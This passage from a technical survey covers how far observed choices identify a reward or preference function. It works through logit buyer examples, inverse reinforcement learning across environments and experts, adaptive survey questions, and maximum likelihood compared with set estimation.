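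This guarantee differs from one about the Hausdorff distance. In the example where the expert reaches P 50.1% of the time, consider a reward of −1 for P and 1 for M. This reward has an incompatibility of only 0.002, because that is how much the expert loses under it. Yet it ranks the two states in the wrong order and is at a distance of 1 from the nearest feasible state-only reward. The mistake is negligible when evaluating the expert's choice in this environment, since the two actions lead to almost the same outcomes. It would matter a great deal in an environment where an agent could go straight to either state.

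## Which new kinds of observation narrow the set

An observation narrows the identified set if it imposes a condition on θ that earlier observations did not. If two records of behaviour come from the same θ, it must satisfy the conditions from both, so the identified set for the combined data is the intersection of the two separate sets. More data of the same kind leaves the identified set unchanged.

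Suppose the buyer also chooses between products C and D, where C has one unit more of feature 1 and one unit less of feature 2, and picks C 60% of the time. The logit formula gives

θ₁ − θ₂ = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

The weights that satisfy this equation form a second line segment, perpendicular to the first. Since θ₁ + θ₂ ≈ 0.847, the segments meet only at about (0.63, 0.22). The weights are now point identified, and we know that the buyer likes feature 2.

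In a finite sample, each equation becomes a strip, and the confidence set is where the two strips overlap. Each strip must have 97.5% coverage for both to contain the true weights at least 95% of the time, so each extends 2.24 standard errors on each side. The table shows the resulting range for θ₁ if the observed shares stay at 70% and 60%.

| Choices between A and B | Choices between C and D | Range of θ₁ |
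|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −1.58 to 2 |
| 10,000 | 0 | −1.20 to 2 |
| 50 | 50 | −0.04 to 1.30 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.15 to 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.58 to 0.67 |

Switching half of the original 100 choices to the new comparison narrows the set far more than adding 9,900 choices of the old kind. Once the data include both comparisons, repeating them is useful again because the only remaining uncertainty comes from sampling error.

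The new comparison must differ enough from the old one. If C had one more unit of feature 1 and 1.1 more units of feature 2 than D, the two equations would still have a single solution. But the analyst would find θ₂ by dividing a small difference in log-odds by 0.1, which multiplies the sampling error by ten. With 100 choices of each kind, the standard error of θ₂ would be about 3, and the permitted range is only 4 wide.

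Combining records also assumes that the weights and the temperature are the same in both records. This can be tested with a third comparison, between two products that are identical except that one has an extra unit of feature 1. The buyer should choose the product with the extra unit 65% of the time. If the true share is 50%, the three sets have no point in common, so either the buyer changed between records or the behavioural model is wrong.

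### The same reward in a different environment

In a sequential problem, a noisy agent's behaviour leaves one number undetermined for each state, the value V(s) of being there. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour in a second environment can determine the rewards up to a constant added to all of them. They assume that two entropy-regularised agents have the same reward function and a known temperature, but different discount factors or transition probabilities. The two agents can be one person observed under two sets of conditions.

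Take the two-state example again, but let the reward depend on the move as well as the state. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1 goes to state 2 70% of the time, whichever state it is in. Its log-odds of 0.847 combine the immediate reward for the move with the value of being in state 2 afterwards. Now suppose a second agent with the same rewards has a discount factor of zero, and goes to state 2 60% of the time. This agent ignores the future, so its log-odds of 0.405 must equal the difference in immediate reward. The other 0.442 of the first agent's log-odds must come from the future:

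0.9 × (V(2) − V(1)) = 0.442, so V(2) − V(1) ≈ 0.49.

Once this difference is known, the formula for feasible rewards gives the reward of each of the four moves, up to a common constant. Observing behaviour cannot reveal the constant, because adding the same amount to every reward does not change any choice.

In general, the analyst writes down the feasible-reward formula for each agent and sets the two equal. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, which are the values of each state to each agent. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if 2n − 1 of these equations are independent. If the agents differ only in their discount factors, the condition is that, for any state values that are not all equal,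 the expected next value depends on the action in at least one state.

Two environments are often enough. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair gave the required 35 independent equations. In a grid of 100 cells, it was enough to change how often a move didn't go as intended, or to change only the discount factor.

These checks used exact transition probabilities. When the probabilities are estimated, random errors can make redundant equations look independent. Cao and colleagues warn that nearly redundant equations also make the recovered reward unstable, as in the buyer's comparison with 1.1 units. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin based on the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the equations are to losing one more independent condition. With four actions, discount factors of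 0.9 and an error of 0.01 in the transition matrices, this value must exceed about 0.025.

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments the agent is observed in. If an agent can't affect the weather, adding 1 to every reward on rainy days changes none of its choices, however much the climate varies between environments. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identified when the state includes a variable that evolves independently of the agent's actions and of everything else. Such variables are common in economics, where a firm may face demand or productivity shocks that it can't influence.

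The remaining ambiguity may not matter for prediction. If observing an agent in a new environment would not narrow the set of rewards, then every reward that fits the observed environments also predicts behaviour correctly in the new one. Rolland and colleagues turn this into another rank condition and test it in a grid where wind pushes the agent. After they had observed four agents under different wind patterns, observing more did not narrow the set. The reward was still not identified, but the recovered one gave the right behaviour under new wind patterns.

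The analyst can also add assumptions. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, two environments gave only 552 of the 799 independent equations required. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, the same two environments identified the three weights exactly, though this result is only as credible as the choice of those three features.

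### Tasks chosen by the learner

An analyst who can design the tasks can learn a person's reward very quickly, at least if the person never makes mistakes. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person who has an unknown reward between −1 and 1 for each state. In each task, the analyst adds a known bonus or penalty to the states' rewards, and the person shows the best behaviour for the combined rewards.

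One algorithm lets the person either stay in each state forever or move to a reference state worth zero. If the person stays in a state with a penalty of 0.5, the state's own reward is at least 0.5, and if the person leaves, it is at most 0.5. The algorithm then moves the penalty to the middle of the remaining range. Each task halves the range, so seven tasks determine every reward to within 0.01.

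Seven tasks are enough for any number of states because each demonstration shows what the person would do in every state, which is a lot to ask when there are thousands of states. The speed also depends on the person making no mistakes. Without mistakes, three or four more tasks divide the error in the estimate by ten, but a single mistake can permanently send the search into the wrong half. With noisy choices, the same improvement takes about a hundred times as many observations.

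Only the additive constant remains unknown. Error-free behaviour normally leaves the scale unknown as well, but the bonuses provide a unit. A person who gives up a bonus of 0.3 to leave a state must dislike being there by at least 0.3.

If someone else chooses the tasks, the learner may never identify the reward. In this version the learner proposes a behaviour for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the proposal falls short of the best by more than some tolerance ε. If the same task keeps coming up, the learner can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more. Amin and colleagues therefore bound the number of mistakes instead. With d unknown numbers, their algorithm makes at most

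2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, whatever the tasks. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1 this is about 1,065. Every mistake rules out part of the remaining set, so an unfamiliar task either goes well or teaches the learner something.

### Less skilled agents

Observing a worse performer can also add conditions, by limiting how bad the actions that an expert avoids can be. In *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) assume that the analyst also observes a weaker agent and knows that its expected total reward from every state is at most ξ below the optimum. For example, a racing team can observe test drivers as well as professionals.

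In one example, the expert takes action 1, the weaker agent takes action 2, and both actions lead to the same place. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The expert's choice implies that action 1's reward is at least as high as action 2's, which leaves half of the square of possible reward pairs. The weaker agent's choice implies that the two rewards differ by at most ξ. If ξ is 0.5, this removes a quarter of the remaining area, and if ξ is 0.1, it removes 81%.

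The new condition limits the loss from an action only if the weaker agent takes it and the expert doesn't. The limit is loose if the weaker agent takes the action rarely. For example, the loss from an action it takes 10% of the time in some state could be up to ten times ξ, because the agent seldom incurs that loss. The values V(s) remain unrestricted, so potential shaping is as much of a problem as before. The zero reward also still fits. To exclude it, the analyst would need to know that the weaker agent is worse by at least some positive amount, a case that Poiani and colleagues also cover.

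ξ is hard to determine without knowing the reward. Poiani and colleagues derive values for several situations, but these can be too large to help. Suppose the weaker agent is optimal for the same reward but has a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9. Their formula then gives ξ = 10, which is also the largest gap that any two policies could have, so the set doesn't shrink. For entropy-regularised agents, however, observing behaviour under a second discount factor can identify the reward up to a constant. This is because a performance bound uses very little of the information in the second agent's behaviour, whereas the entropy-regularised model uses the exact choice frequencies and depends on them having the assumed form.

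An analyst who observes weaker agents must also estimate their policies. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, estimating the smaller set is at least as hard as estimating the original one. It can be much harder if the weaker agents take some actions very rarely.

### Questions that cut the remaining set

In a survey, the analyst can choose each question based on the previous answers. Market researchers have done this since the early 2000s with polyhedral methods, named after the flat-sided shape of the set of weights that fit the answers. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) treats each answer as an inequality that cuts off part of this set.

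Suppose a respondent's weights on battery life and screen size are positive and sum to 1. A respondent who prefers a unit of battery life to a unit of screen size must give battery life a weight of at least 0.5. A choice between one unit of battery life and three of screen size then splits the remaining range at 0.75. Asking whether the respondent would like more of both wouldn't narrow the range, because every weight in it predicts the same answer.

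With more features, many questions would halve the set. Toubia and colleagues choose one whose cut passes through the set's centre and across its longest axis. Cutting along that axis would leave a set just as long and even thinner, so the analyst would gain precision mainly where it was already high. The buyer's second comparison likewise cuts across the long segment that the first one left.

This method usually worked well, but there was no proof that the set would shrink to a point, because successive cuts could be nearly parallel. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) avoids this by asking questions in rounds, with the cuts in each round at right angles to one another. For five features whose weights sum to 1, 68 questions are guaranteed to reduce the set's diameter to a tenth of its initial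 limit. This guarantee is conservative, since about 14 questions would shrink the volume by a corresponding amount if each one halved it exactly. In the paper's experiments with several features, the new method converged about as well as the old one.

Both methods set the scale of the weights by convention, for example by making them sum to 1. They also rule out weights as if every answer were correct, so one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true weights. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* replaces these hard cuts with probabilities that allow for errors. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) keeps a set but assumes a limit on the size of errors in the answers, then chooses questions based on the worst remaining case.

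### Choosing observations when behaviour is noisy

A noisy agent's answer rarely rules anything out completely, so the analyst looks for the observation that should add the most information. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) does this for demonstrations in different environments. It measures how much behaviour in each environment would change if the parameters moved in a given direction. If behaviour would not change, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal the parameters in that direction. For the buyer, each choice between A and B adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 units of information about θ₁ + θ₂ and none about θ₁ − θ₂.

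Their algorithm first requests demonstrations in every available environment to get a rough estimate. It then picks the environment that would add the most information relative to what the analyst already has. In theory, the loss from using the estimated reward in any of these environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. Errors in the parameters shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, but the loss from a small error is proportional to its square.

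In simulations, this selection needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the temperature is known. If a direction in the reward weights doesn't affect behaviour in any available environment, selecting among those environments cannot recover it, though it may still matter in a new one.

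The analyst's uncertainty about an expert's next choice is a poor guide to how much that choice would reveal about the reward. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an expert's action can be hard to predict simply because several actions are equally good. Watching the expert choose among them again would reveal little.

For comparisons between two items, *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule much like the one from polyhedral methods. The items in the best pair lie on opposite sides of the current estimate, along the direction of greatest uncertainty. They are also a moderate distance apart, because people answer unreliably when two items are almost identical or have too little in common. A standard model with constant noise does not account for the second problem, so it favours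 pairs that are very far apart.

The most informative question also depends on the purpose. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) asks clinicians to compare pairs of patient outcomes, and selects the pairs that should reveal most about the treatment effect of interest. A question isn't useful for this purpose if it would narrow the range of weights clinicians might give each outcome without affecting the estimated treatment effect.

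Careful selection doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active and random selection of preference pairs for training language models, on equal budgets, and finds that random selection is hard to beat. One plausible reason is that the candidate pairs are already varied, so a random sample imposes many different conditions. Selection can help much more when the default is to keep asking the same question, as it was for the buyer with A and B.

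## Maximum likelihood applied to the same data

Once the buyer has made 100 choices between A and B and 100 between C and D, only one pair of weights fits the observed shares, and maximum likelihood works well. The log-likelihood is smooth, with a single peak at about (0.63, 0.22) that an ordinary optimiser finds almost instantly. If the behavioural model is correct, the estimate is consistent, so it approaches the true weights as the sample grows. It is also asymptotically efficient, meaning that no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

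The curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak also gives the standard errors. If the curvature is sharp, slightly different weights fit much worse and the estimate is precise. The information matrix measures this curvature in every direction. The 100 choices between A and B contribute 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 units of information about θ₁ + θ₂, and the choices between C and D contribute 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 units about θ₁ − θ₂. Together they give a matrix with rows (45, −3) and (−3, 45). Its inverse has 0.0223 on the diagonal, so each weight has a standard error of √0.0223 ≈ 0.149.

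The 95% interval for θ₁ is therefore 0.33 to 0.92. The two overlapping strips gave a wider range, 0.15 to 1.10, because they have to contain both weights at once. So an analyst who reports a maximum likelihood estimate with its standard error has already reported a confidence set. Set estimation treats ambiguity differently from maximum likelihood, but there is no ambiguity in this example.

Chen and colleagues prove that their likelihood-based confidence sets are also efficient when a regular model is point identified, so set methods need not be less precise in this case. They suggest reporting these sets next to conventional intervals as a sensitivity check, because those intervals are valid only under point identification, which is often hard to verify in a complicated model.

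### When the likelihood is flat

Without the choices between C and D, both rows of the information matrix are (21, 21). The matrix has no inverse, so the usual formula gives no standard errors. Every pair of weights on the buyer's segment is now a maximum likelihood estimate.

An optimiser will still return an answer. The slope of the log-likelihood is the same for both weights:

100 × (0.7 − predicted share of A).

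An algorithm that follows this gradient always changes both weights by the same amount and stops when the predicted share is 70%. If it starts at (0, 0), it ends at (0.42, 0.42). If it starts at (1, 0), it ends at (0.92, −0.08), and the analyst would conclude that the buyer slightly dislikes feature 2.

Some software replaces the missing inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the flat direction. Such software would report a standard error of 0.11 for each weight, as if the analyst had assumed the weights are equal.

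A singular information matrix is at least a useful warning that a model's parameters may not be identified. *Properties and maximum likelihood estimation of the gamma-normal and related probability distributions* (2024) relies on Thomas Rothenberg's 1971 theorem that parameters are locally identified if and only if this matrix is non-singular. When the matrix is hard to calculate, the paper simulates a large sample from the model and checks the matrix for that sample. A non-singular matrix rules out other solutions nearby, but there could still be one far away.

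*Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) lists several methods for singular cases, including confidence regions that keep their coverage even if the matrix is singular at some parameter values. Likelihood-ratio sets avoid the problem because they compare likelihoods without inverting the matrix.

Analysts often add a penalty for large weights, which makes the estimate unique. With a very small penalty on θ₁² + θ₂², the estimate is the point of the segment closest to zero, (0.42, 0.42), called the smallest-norm solution. The penalty also makes the matrix invertible, but the standard errors then depend on how strong the penalty is. Subtracting (θ₁² + θ₂²)/2 from the log-likelihood gives each weight a standard error of about 0.72. With the same choices by the buyer, a penalty ten times as strong lowers it to 0.24.

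The smallest-norm solution also depends on the units. Suppose the analyst measures feature 1 in half-units, so that A has two more of them than B. The solution is then 0.34 per half-unit of feature 1 and 0.17 per unit of feature 2. In the original units this is (0.68, 0.17), so changing only the units makes the buyer seem to care four times as much about feature 1 as about feature 2.

Penalising |θ₁| + |θ₂| instead would not select a single estimate, because every split of 0.847 into two non-negative weights has the same penalty.

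### Predicting a new choice

Suppose the analyst has seen only choices between A and B and wants to predict the choice between C and D, where C has one more unit of feature 1 and one less of feature 2 than D. The smallest-norm weights are equal, so C and D have the same value and the predicted share of C is 50%. In the identified set, θ₁ − θ₂ can be anything from −3.15 to 3.15, so the share of C can be anything from about 4% to 96%.

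| Extra units of each feature | Smallest-norm prediction | Range in the identified set |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 70% | 70% |
| (2, 2) | 84% | 84% |
| (1, 0) | 60% | 24% to 88% |
| (1, −1) | 50% | 4% to 96% |

The first two predictions depend only on the sum of the weights, so they are the same whichever maximiser the analyst uses. The other two also depend on the difference between the weights, which the data do not constrain.

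The standard error can be badly misleading here. With the pseudo-inverse, the errors in the two weights are always equal, so they cancel when we subtract one weight from the other. The 50% prediction would therefore have a standard error of zero, the smallest in the table, even though it is the least certain prediction. It would also stay at 50% whatever share of A the analyst had observed. When the buyer did choose between C and D, the share of C was 60%, so the prediction was off by 10 points, but it could just as easily have been off by 40.

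An analyst could instead report all the maximisers. Chen and colleagues define the identified set as all values that maximise the likelihood in an unlimited sample, so the maximisers in the actual sample are a natural estimate of it. For the buyer, these maximisers form the segment where θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.847. This estimate shows the ambiguity but ignores sampling error, and because the segment has no width, it will almost always miss the true weights by a little.

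### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the most popular likelihood method for sequential problems, using it to infer what taxi drivers care about from the routes they take. Each route was described by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. Many probability distributions over routes have the same feature averages as the drivers' routes. The method chooses the one with the highest entropy, which favours no route more than those averages require.

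When moves have certain outcomes, this distribution has a logit form:

probability of a route is proportional to exp(θ · features of the route).

The θ that makes the model's feature averages match the drivers' is also the maximum likelihood estimate. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight is the drivers' average for that feature minus the model's average, so every slope is zero when the averages match.

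Maximum entropy selects a distribution of behaviour, though people often describe it as the solution to ambiguous rewards. Several rewards can still produce that distribution. For example, if the features included road length in both miles and kilometres, the analyst could shift weight from one to the other without changing any route's probability. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes the method as selecting the policy with the most entropy, with the reward following only implicitly from the feature-matching conditions.

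Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the version for environments with chance events. It maximises causal entropy, which measures the randomness of each action given only what the agent knows at the time. Each feature average that the policy must match has a Lagrange multiplier, roughly a price for missing the target, and these multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. The algorithm has four steps:

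1. Choose initial weights.
2. Compute the entropy-regularised policy for those weights.
3. Raise the weight of each feature that the demonstrator collects more of than the policy does, and lower the others.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the totals match.

As with the buyer, the algorithm's starting point determines which of the equally well-fitting rewards it returns. In the two-state example, the noisy agent goes to state 2 70% of the time, and any reward with R₂ − R₁ ≈ 0.94 fits. Total visits to the two states are fixed, so the algorithm raises one reward by as much as it lowers the other. If (R₁, R₂) starts at (0, 0), it ends at (−0.47, 0.47), and the agent seems to dislike state 1. The agent seems to like both states if the algorithm starts at (0.5, 0.5), because it then ends at (0.03, 0.97).

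Much of the apparent precision comes from restrictions on the reward. In this example, a reward that depends only on the state leaves one number undetermined, while a reward for each move would leave two. Gleave and Toyer note that the likelihood approach also works with non-linear rewards, such as neural networks. The entropy argument does not apply to these, but the method still seems to perform well.

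The estimate also depends on the form of noise the analyst assumes. Ziebart and colleagues consider a driver with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. In their model, each route has a probability of one third. In a second model, the driver applies the logit rule at each junction and values each road by the best route it leads to. The separate route then has a probability of one half, and the other two have a quarter each. If drivers use each route a third of the time, an analyst using the second model would conclude that the two overlapping routes are better than the separate one by ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

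The route formula has a larger problem when outcomes depend on chance. An analyst can multiply each route's weight by the probability of its chance events, but Gleave and Toyer show that this makes the modelled agent seek risk. Suppose a safe route has a total reward of 8, and a shortcut has a 0.5 probability of succeeding, with a reward of 10 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails. The successful shortcut has a weight of 0.5 × e¹⁰ ≈ 11,000, the safe route has e⁸ ≈ 3,000, and the failed shortcut has almost none. The modelled agent therefore takes the shortcut 79% of the time, although its expected reward is −45. The causal version avoids this by evaluating each action before its outcome is known.

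For discounted problems, Gleave and Toyer use a modified likelihood that gives later actions less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action ten steps into the future counts as about a third of an observation. The weighted likelihood is no longer the probability of the data, so the usual formula for standard errors does not apply even if the reward is identified.

The method predicts behaviour well. Ziebart and colleagues recorded over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and modelled a road network with more than 300,000 segments. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the actual one, compared with 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. These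 figures support the predictions but not the individual weights, since another set of weights with the same route probabilities would have scored the same.

Maximum-likelihood methods are still in use. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a reward by maximising the likelihood of demonstrated actions. Gleave and Toyer report that maximum-entropy methods had scaled to learning from images and to simulated robots, while Bayesian methods, which return a distribution over rewards, had worked only in fairly simple environments.

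### A guarantee about likelihood

In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) apply maximum likelihood when the analyst has only a fixed record and cannot try new actions. They first estimate how the environment works from recorded transitions. They then look for the reward whose best policy makes the expert's actions most probable. When computing that policy, they subtract a penalty from the reward wherever their estimate of the environment is uncertain.

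Their theorem requires enough data only about the states and actions that the expert visits, whereas the feasible set also depends on where untried actions lead. The theorem can require less because it guarantees only that the likelihood of the estimated reward is within ε of the highest possible likelihood. A reward can meet this standard and still be far from the true one. For example, the buyer's weights of (2, −1.15) and (−1.15, 2) have exactly the same likelihood.

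The penalty also affects the inferred reward. If nobody in the record turned right, the penalty makes turning right unattractive in the model, so the analyst no longer needs the reward to explain why the drivers avoided it. This is reasonable if the drivers were also unsure where the road led. If they knew, the analyst is wrongly attributing their choice to uncertainty.

### Reward models fitted to comparisons

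Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses to the same prompt. The reward model is a neural network that assigns each response a score, and training maximises the likelihood of the choices under the Bradley–Terry model. This produces a single reward model that can score responses nobody has compared.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt do not determine the overall level of that prompt's scores. The size of the differences between scores comes from the assumption that people make logit errors with the same temperature everywhere. The network's design and training determine how it generalises from the responses people compared, and therefore how it scores new ones.

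When choices are unanimous, the estimate depends heavily on the penalty. If ten out of ten people prefer response 1 to response 2, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap in scores grows, so there is no maximum likelihood estimate. Subtracting half the squared gap from the log-likelihood gives a gap of about 1.6, which implies that 84% of people would prefer response 1. A penalty one tenth as strong gives a gap of about 3.4 and a prediction of 97%. Stopping training early limits the gap in a similar way. The ten choices show that the gap is probably positive and not small, but they put no upper limit on it.

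### Least-squares and smallest-norm rewards

Another way to get a single reward is to estimate the behaviour first and then choose a reward by an explicit rule. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a noisy expert with a known temperature λ. They estimate the expert's policy by penalised maximum likelihood. Each choice of state values V gives one reward that fits this policy. They choose the V that minimises the average squared reward, weighting each state and action by how often the expert visits it. Exactly one reward achieves this minimum. It is again a smallest-norm solution, but the norm depends on the expert's behaviour.

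For the two-state agent with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and a reward for each move, the rule gives these rewards:

| Move | Least-squares reward |
|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | −0.62 |
| Go from state 1 to state 2 | −0.15 |
| Go from state 2 to state 1 | −0.20 |
| Stay in state 2 | 0.27 |

Under the least-squares reward, going to state 2 has an immediate advantage of 0.47 from either state, and the other 0.38 of the agent's log-odds comes from the future value of being there. A second agent with the same rewards made it possible to identify the true figures, which were 0.405 and 0.442. The least-squares figures are fairly close only by coincidence, because in this environment the rule attributes a share of 1/(1 + γ²), or 55%, to the immediate reward whatever the agent's motives.

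Belomestny and colleagues acknowledge that their rule selects a representative reward without removing the ambiguity, but having a definite target lets them say how fast the estimate converges. Their method finds the least-squares reward by projection, which never increases the distance between two points. Errors in the estimated log-probabilities therefore do not grow when they are converted into a reward. If a model with a fixed number of parameters contains the true policy and there is no penalty, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N for N observations.

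Convergence can be much slower if the analyst knows only that the agent's long-run values vary smoothly with the state. With ten state variables and values that are roughly twice differentiable, halving the error bound takes about 128 times as much data, instead of four times as much. These results assume the analyst can compute the projection exactly. If the transition probabilities are unknown, errors in approximating them can grow by a factor of up to 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 18 when γ = 0.9.

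Liao and colleagues also analyse a smallest-norm estimate for zero-sum games. They prove that it converges at the N^(−1/2) rate if all the equations derived from the players' behaviour are independent. Without this condition, small errors can move the estimate a long way. Suppose two equations are both θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.847, so the smallest-norm solution is about (0.42, 0.42). If sampling error turns them into θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.85 and θ₁ + 1.01θ₂ = 0.84, the only solution is (1.85, −1). The theorem does not cover their simulated game with unidentified weights, because its ten equations in six weights cannot all be independent.

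Smallest-norm rules work particularly badly for an agent that always acts optimally, because the smallest feasible reward is zero everywhere. Lazzati and Metelli use the centroid, or average point, of the feasible set. For the optimal two-state agent, this set is a triangle with centroid (−1/3, 1/3). The centroid ranks the states sensibly, but its exact position depends on the analyst's chosen reward limits of −1 and 1.

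### Maximum likelihood for behaviour and a set for the reward

The policy can be identified even when the reward isn't, so an analyst can estimate the policy by maximum likelihood and still keep every reward that fits it. Liao and colleagues do this in the second version of their algorithm for games with several stages.

The first version, which needs players to visit every state, can require a lot of data. In the simulated game with 4 states, if the rarest state had a probability of 10% at each stage and the rarest action a probability of 5%, the theorem would require at least 2.4 million recorded episodes for 95% confidence in the estimated strategies. If the rarest state's probability were 1% instead, the minimum would be 24 million.

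The second version assumes a logit formula for each player's strategy:

probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(ϑ · ψ(s,a)),

where ψ is a known list of features and ϑ contains the unknown weights. Maximum likelihood estimates ϑ from all the states together, so the analyst can predict the strategy even in a state that no player visited. The algorithm then builds the set of payoff weights as before, but multiplies each state's squared errors by the share of visits to that state. With high probability, this set contains the whole identified set.

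Without the minimum probability for each state, the theorem bounds only an average error over the states that players visit. An error of 5 in a state with a probability of 0.1% adds only 0.005 to this average. Such an error matters little for explaining behaviour in the same game, but it could matter a great deal if a change in the rules made the state common. The bound still grows with the square root of the number of states.

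The logit formula is a stronger assumption than it may appear. A player's equilibrium strategy does have a logit form, but the correct features are averages over the opponent's actions, so they depend on the opponent's unknown strategy. The analyst must therefore find features in advance that capture how the opponent's play varies between states. If the features miss this variation, the estimated strategies will be wrong, and the set of rewards may exclude the true one.

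Like Liao and colleagues, Belomestny and colleagues first estimate a policy by maximum likelihood, but they then choose one reward instead of keeping a set. An analyst could easily report both, giving the least-squares reward as a convenient example and the set as the range of alternatives.

None of these studies directly compares a maximum likelihood estimate of the reward with a set estimate on the same data. Liao and colleagues do not include a maximum likelihood estimate in their simulations. Zeng and colleagues find that their method outperforms earlier ones on simulated robot tasks, but neither their method nor the earlier ones report sets of rewards. The comparison below therefore rests on theory and on the worked examples.

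| | Maximum likelihood estimate | Set estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | A probability for every choice; point identification for the usual standard errors | A behavioural model, which may give only inequalities; often limits on the parameters |
| Precision | Efficient in large samples under point identification; otherwise standard errors can be meaningless | Can be equally efficient under point identification; otherwise limited by the size of the identified set |
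| Computation | Usually one optimisation, which can handle large environments and neural networks | Often a separate test for each candidate, which is hard with many parameters |
| Prediction | One number, even where the objectives that fit disagree | A range, which may be too wide to be useful |
| Ambiguity | Easy to miss unless the analyst looks for flat directions | Visible in the size and shape of the set |

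## Acting when several objectives remain

Suppose a shop has room for one more product and knows only that the buyer picks A over B 70% of the time, so θ₁ + θ₂ ≈ 0.847. The shop can choose between A and B without more information, because A is better under every pair of weights that fits. Even with 100 recorded choices, θ₁ + θ₂ is at least 0.42 throughout the 95% confidence set, so the shop can stock A with at least 95% confidence.

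Ambiguity is equally harmless when an agent copies an expert in the expert's own environment. Under the always-optimal model, the expert's behaviour is optimal for every feasible reward, so an exact copy is also optimal, whichever reward is true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, explain that many earlier methods could ignore ambiguity because their designers mostly wanted to imitate an expert. Problems appeared when researchers used the inferred rewards in new environments.

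The shop's decision is harder if the candidates are C, with one unit of feature 1, and D, with one unit of feature 2. C is better if θ₁ exceeds θ₂, but θ₁ − θ₂ ranges from −3.15 to 3.15 along the segment. The shop could take any pair of weights that fits and act as if it were true, as an analyst does when planning with whichever maximum likelihood estimate the optimiser returns. A more cautious shop would minimise its loss under the worst pair of weights. It could also minimise its average loss, but then it has to decide how likely each part of the segment is.

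### Minimising the worst-case loss

In Lazzati and Metelli's framework, every piece of evidence is a constraint on the reward. The table gives some examples.

| Evidence | Rewards that remain |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of an optimal expert | Those under which no policy earns more than the expert's |
| Behaviour of an expert at most t below the best | Those under which the best policy earns at most t more |
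| A judge prefers one trajectory to another | Those that give the preferred trajectory at least as high a total |
| A noisy judge prefers it with a known probability | Those for which the logit formula gives that probability |
| A judge prefers one agent's overall behaviour to another's | Those that give the preferred policy at least as high an expected total |

The identified set contains the rewards that satisfy all the constraints. An analyst can also add unusual statements as constraints, such as that one move is worth 80% of a whole trajectory.

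The purpose of the analysis enters through a loss function L(r, x), which is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. If x is a policy for a new environment, the loss is how much less it earns than the best policy there. If x is an estimate of some quantity, the loss is the size of the error. The analyst then chooses the x that minimises

the largest value of L(r, x) over all rewards r in the identified set.

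Lazzati and Metelli call the worst-case loss of this best choice the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for that purpose.

Suppose the shop wants to estimate θ₁ − θ₂. The worst-case error of any guess is its distance from the farther end of the range, so the best guess is 0 and the uninformativeness is about 3.15. The uninformativeness would be about 19 if the weights had limits of −10 and 10. The same data have zero uninformativeness for estimating θ₁ + θ₂.

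The index also shows how much each kind of additional data would help. With 100 choices between A and B, the 95% confidence set allows an error of up to 3.58. Another 9,900 choices between A and B would lower this to 3.20, whereas 100 choices between C and D would lower it to about 0.40.

Skalse and colleagues used a stricter criterion, under which data are good enough for a purpose only if every reward in the set leads to the same outcome. Lazzati and Metelli give an example where this is too strict. Two rewards fit the data, one giving three actions 1, 0 and 0, and the other giving them 0.9, 1 and 0. The best action differs between the two rewards, so the data fail the criterion, but an agent that takes action 1 loses at most 0.1.

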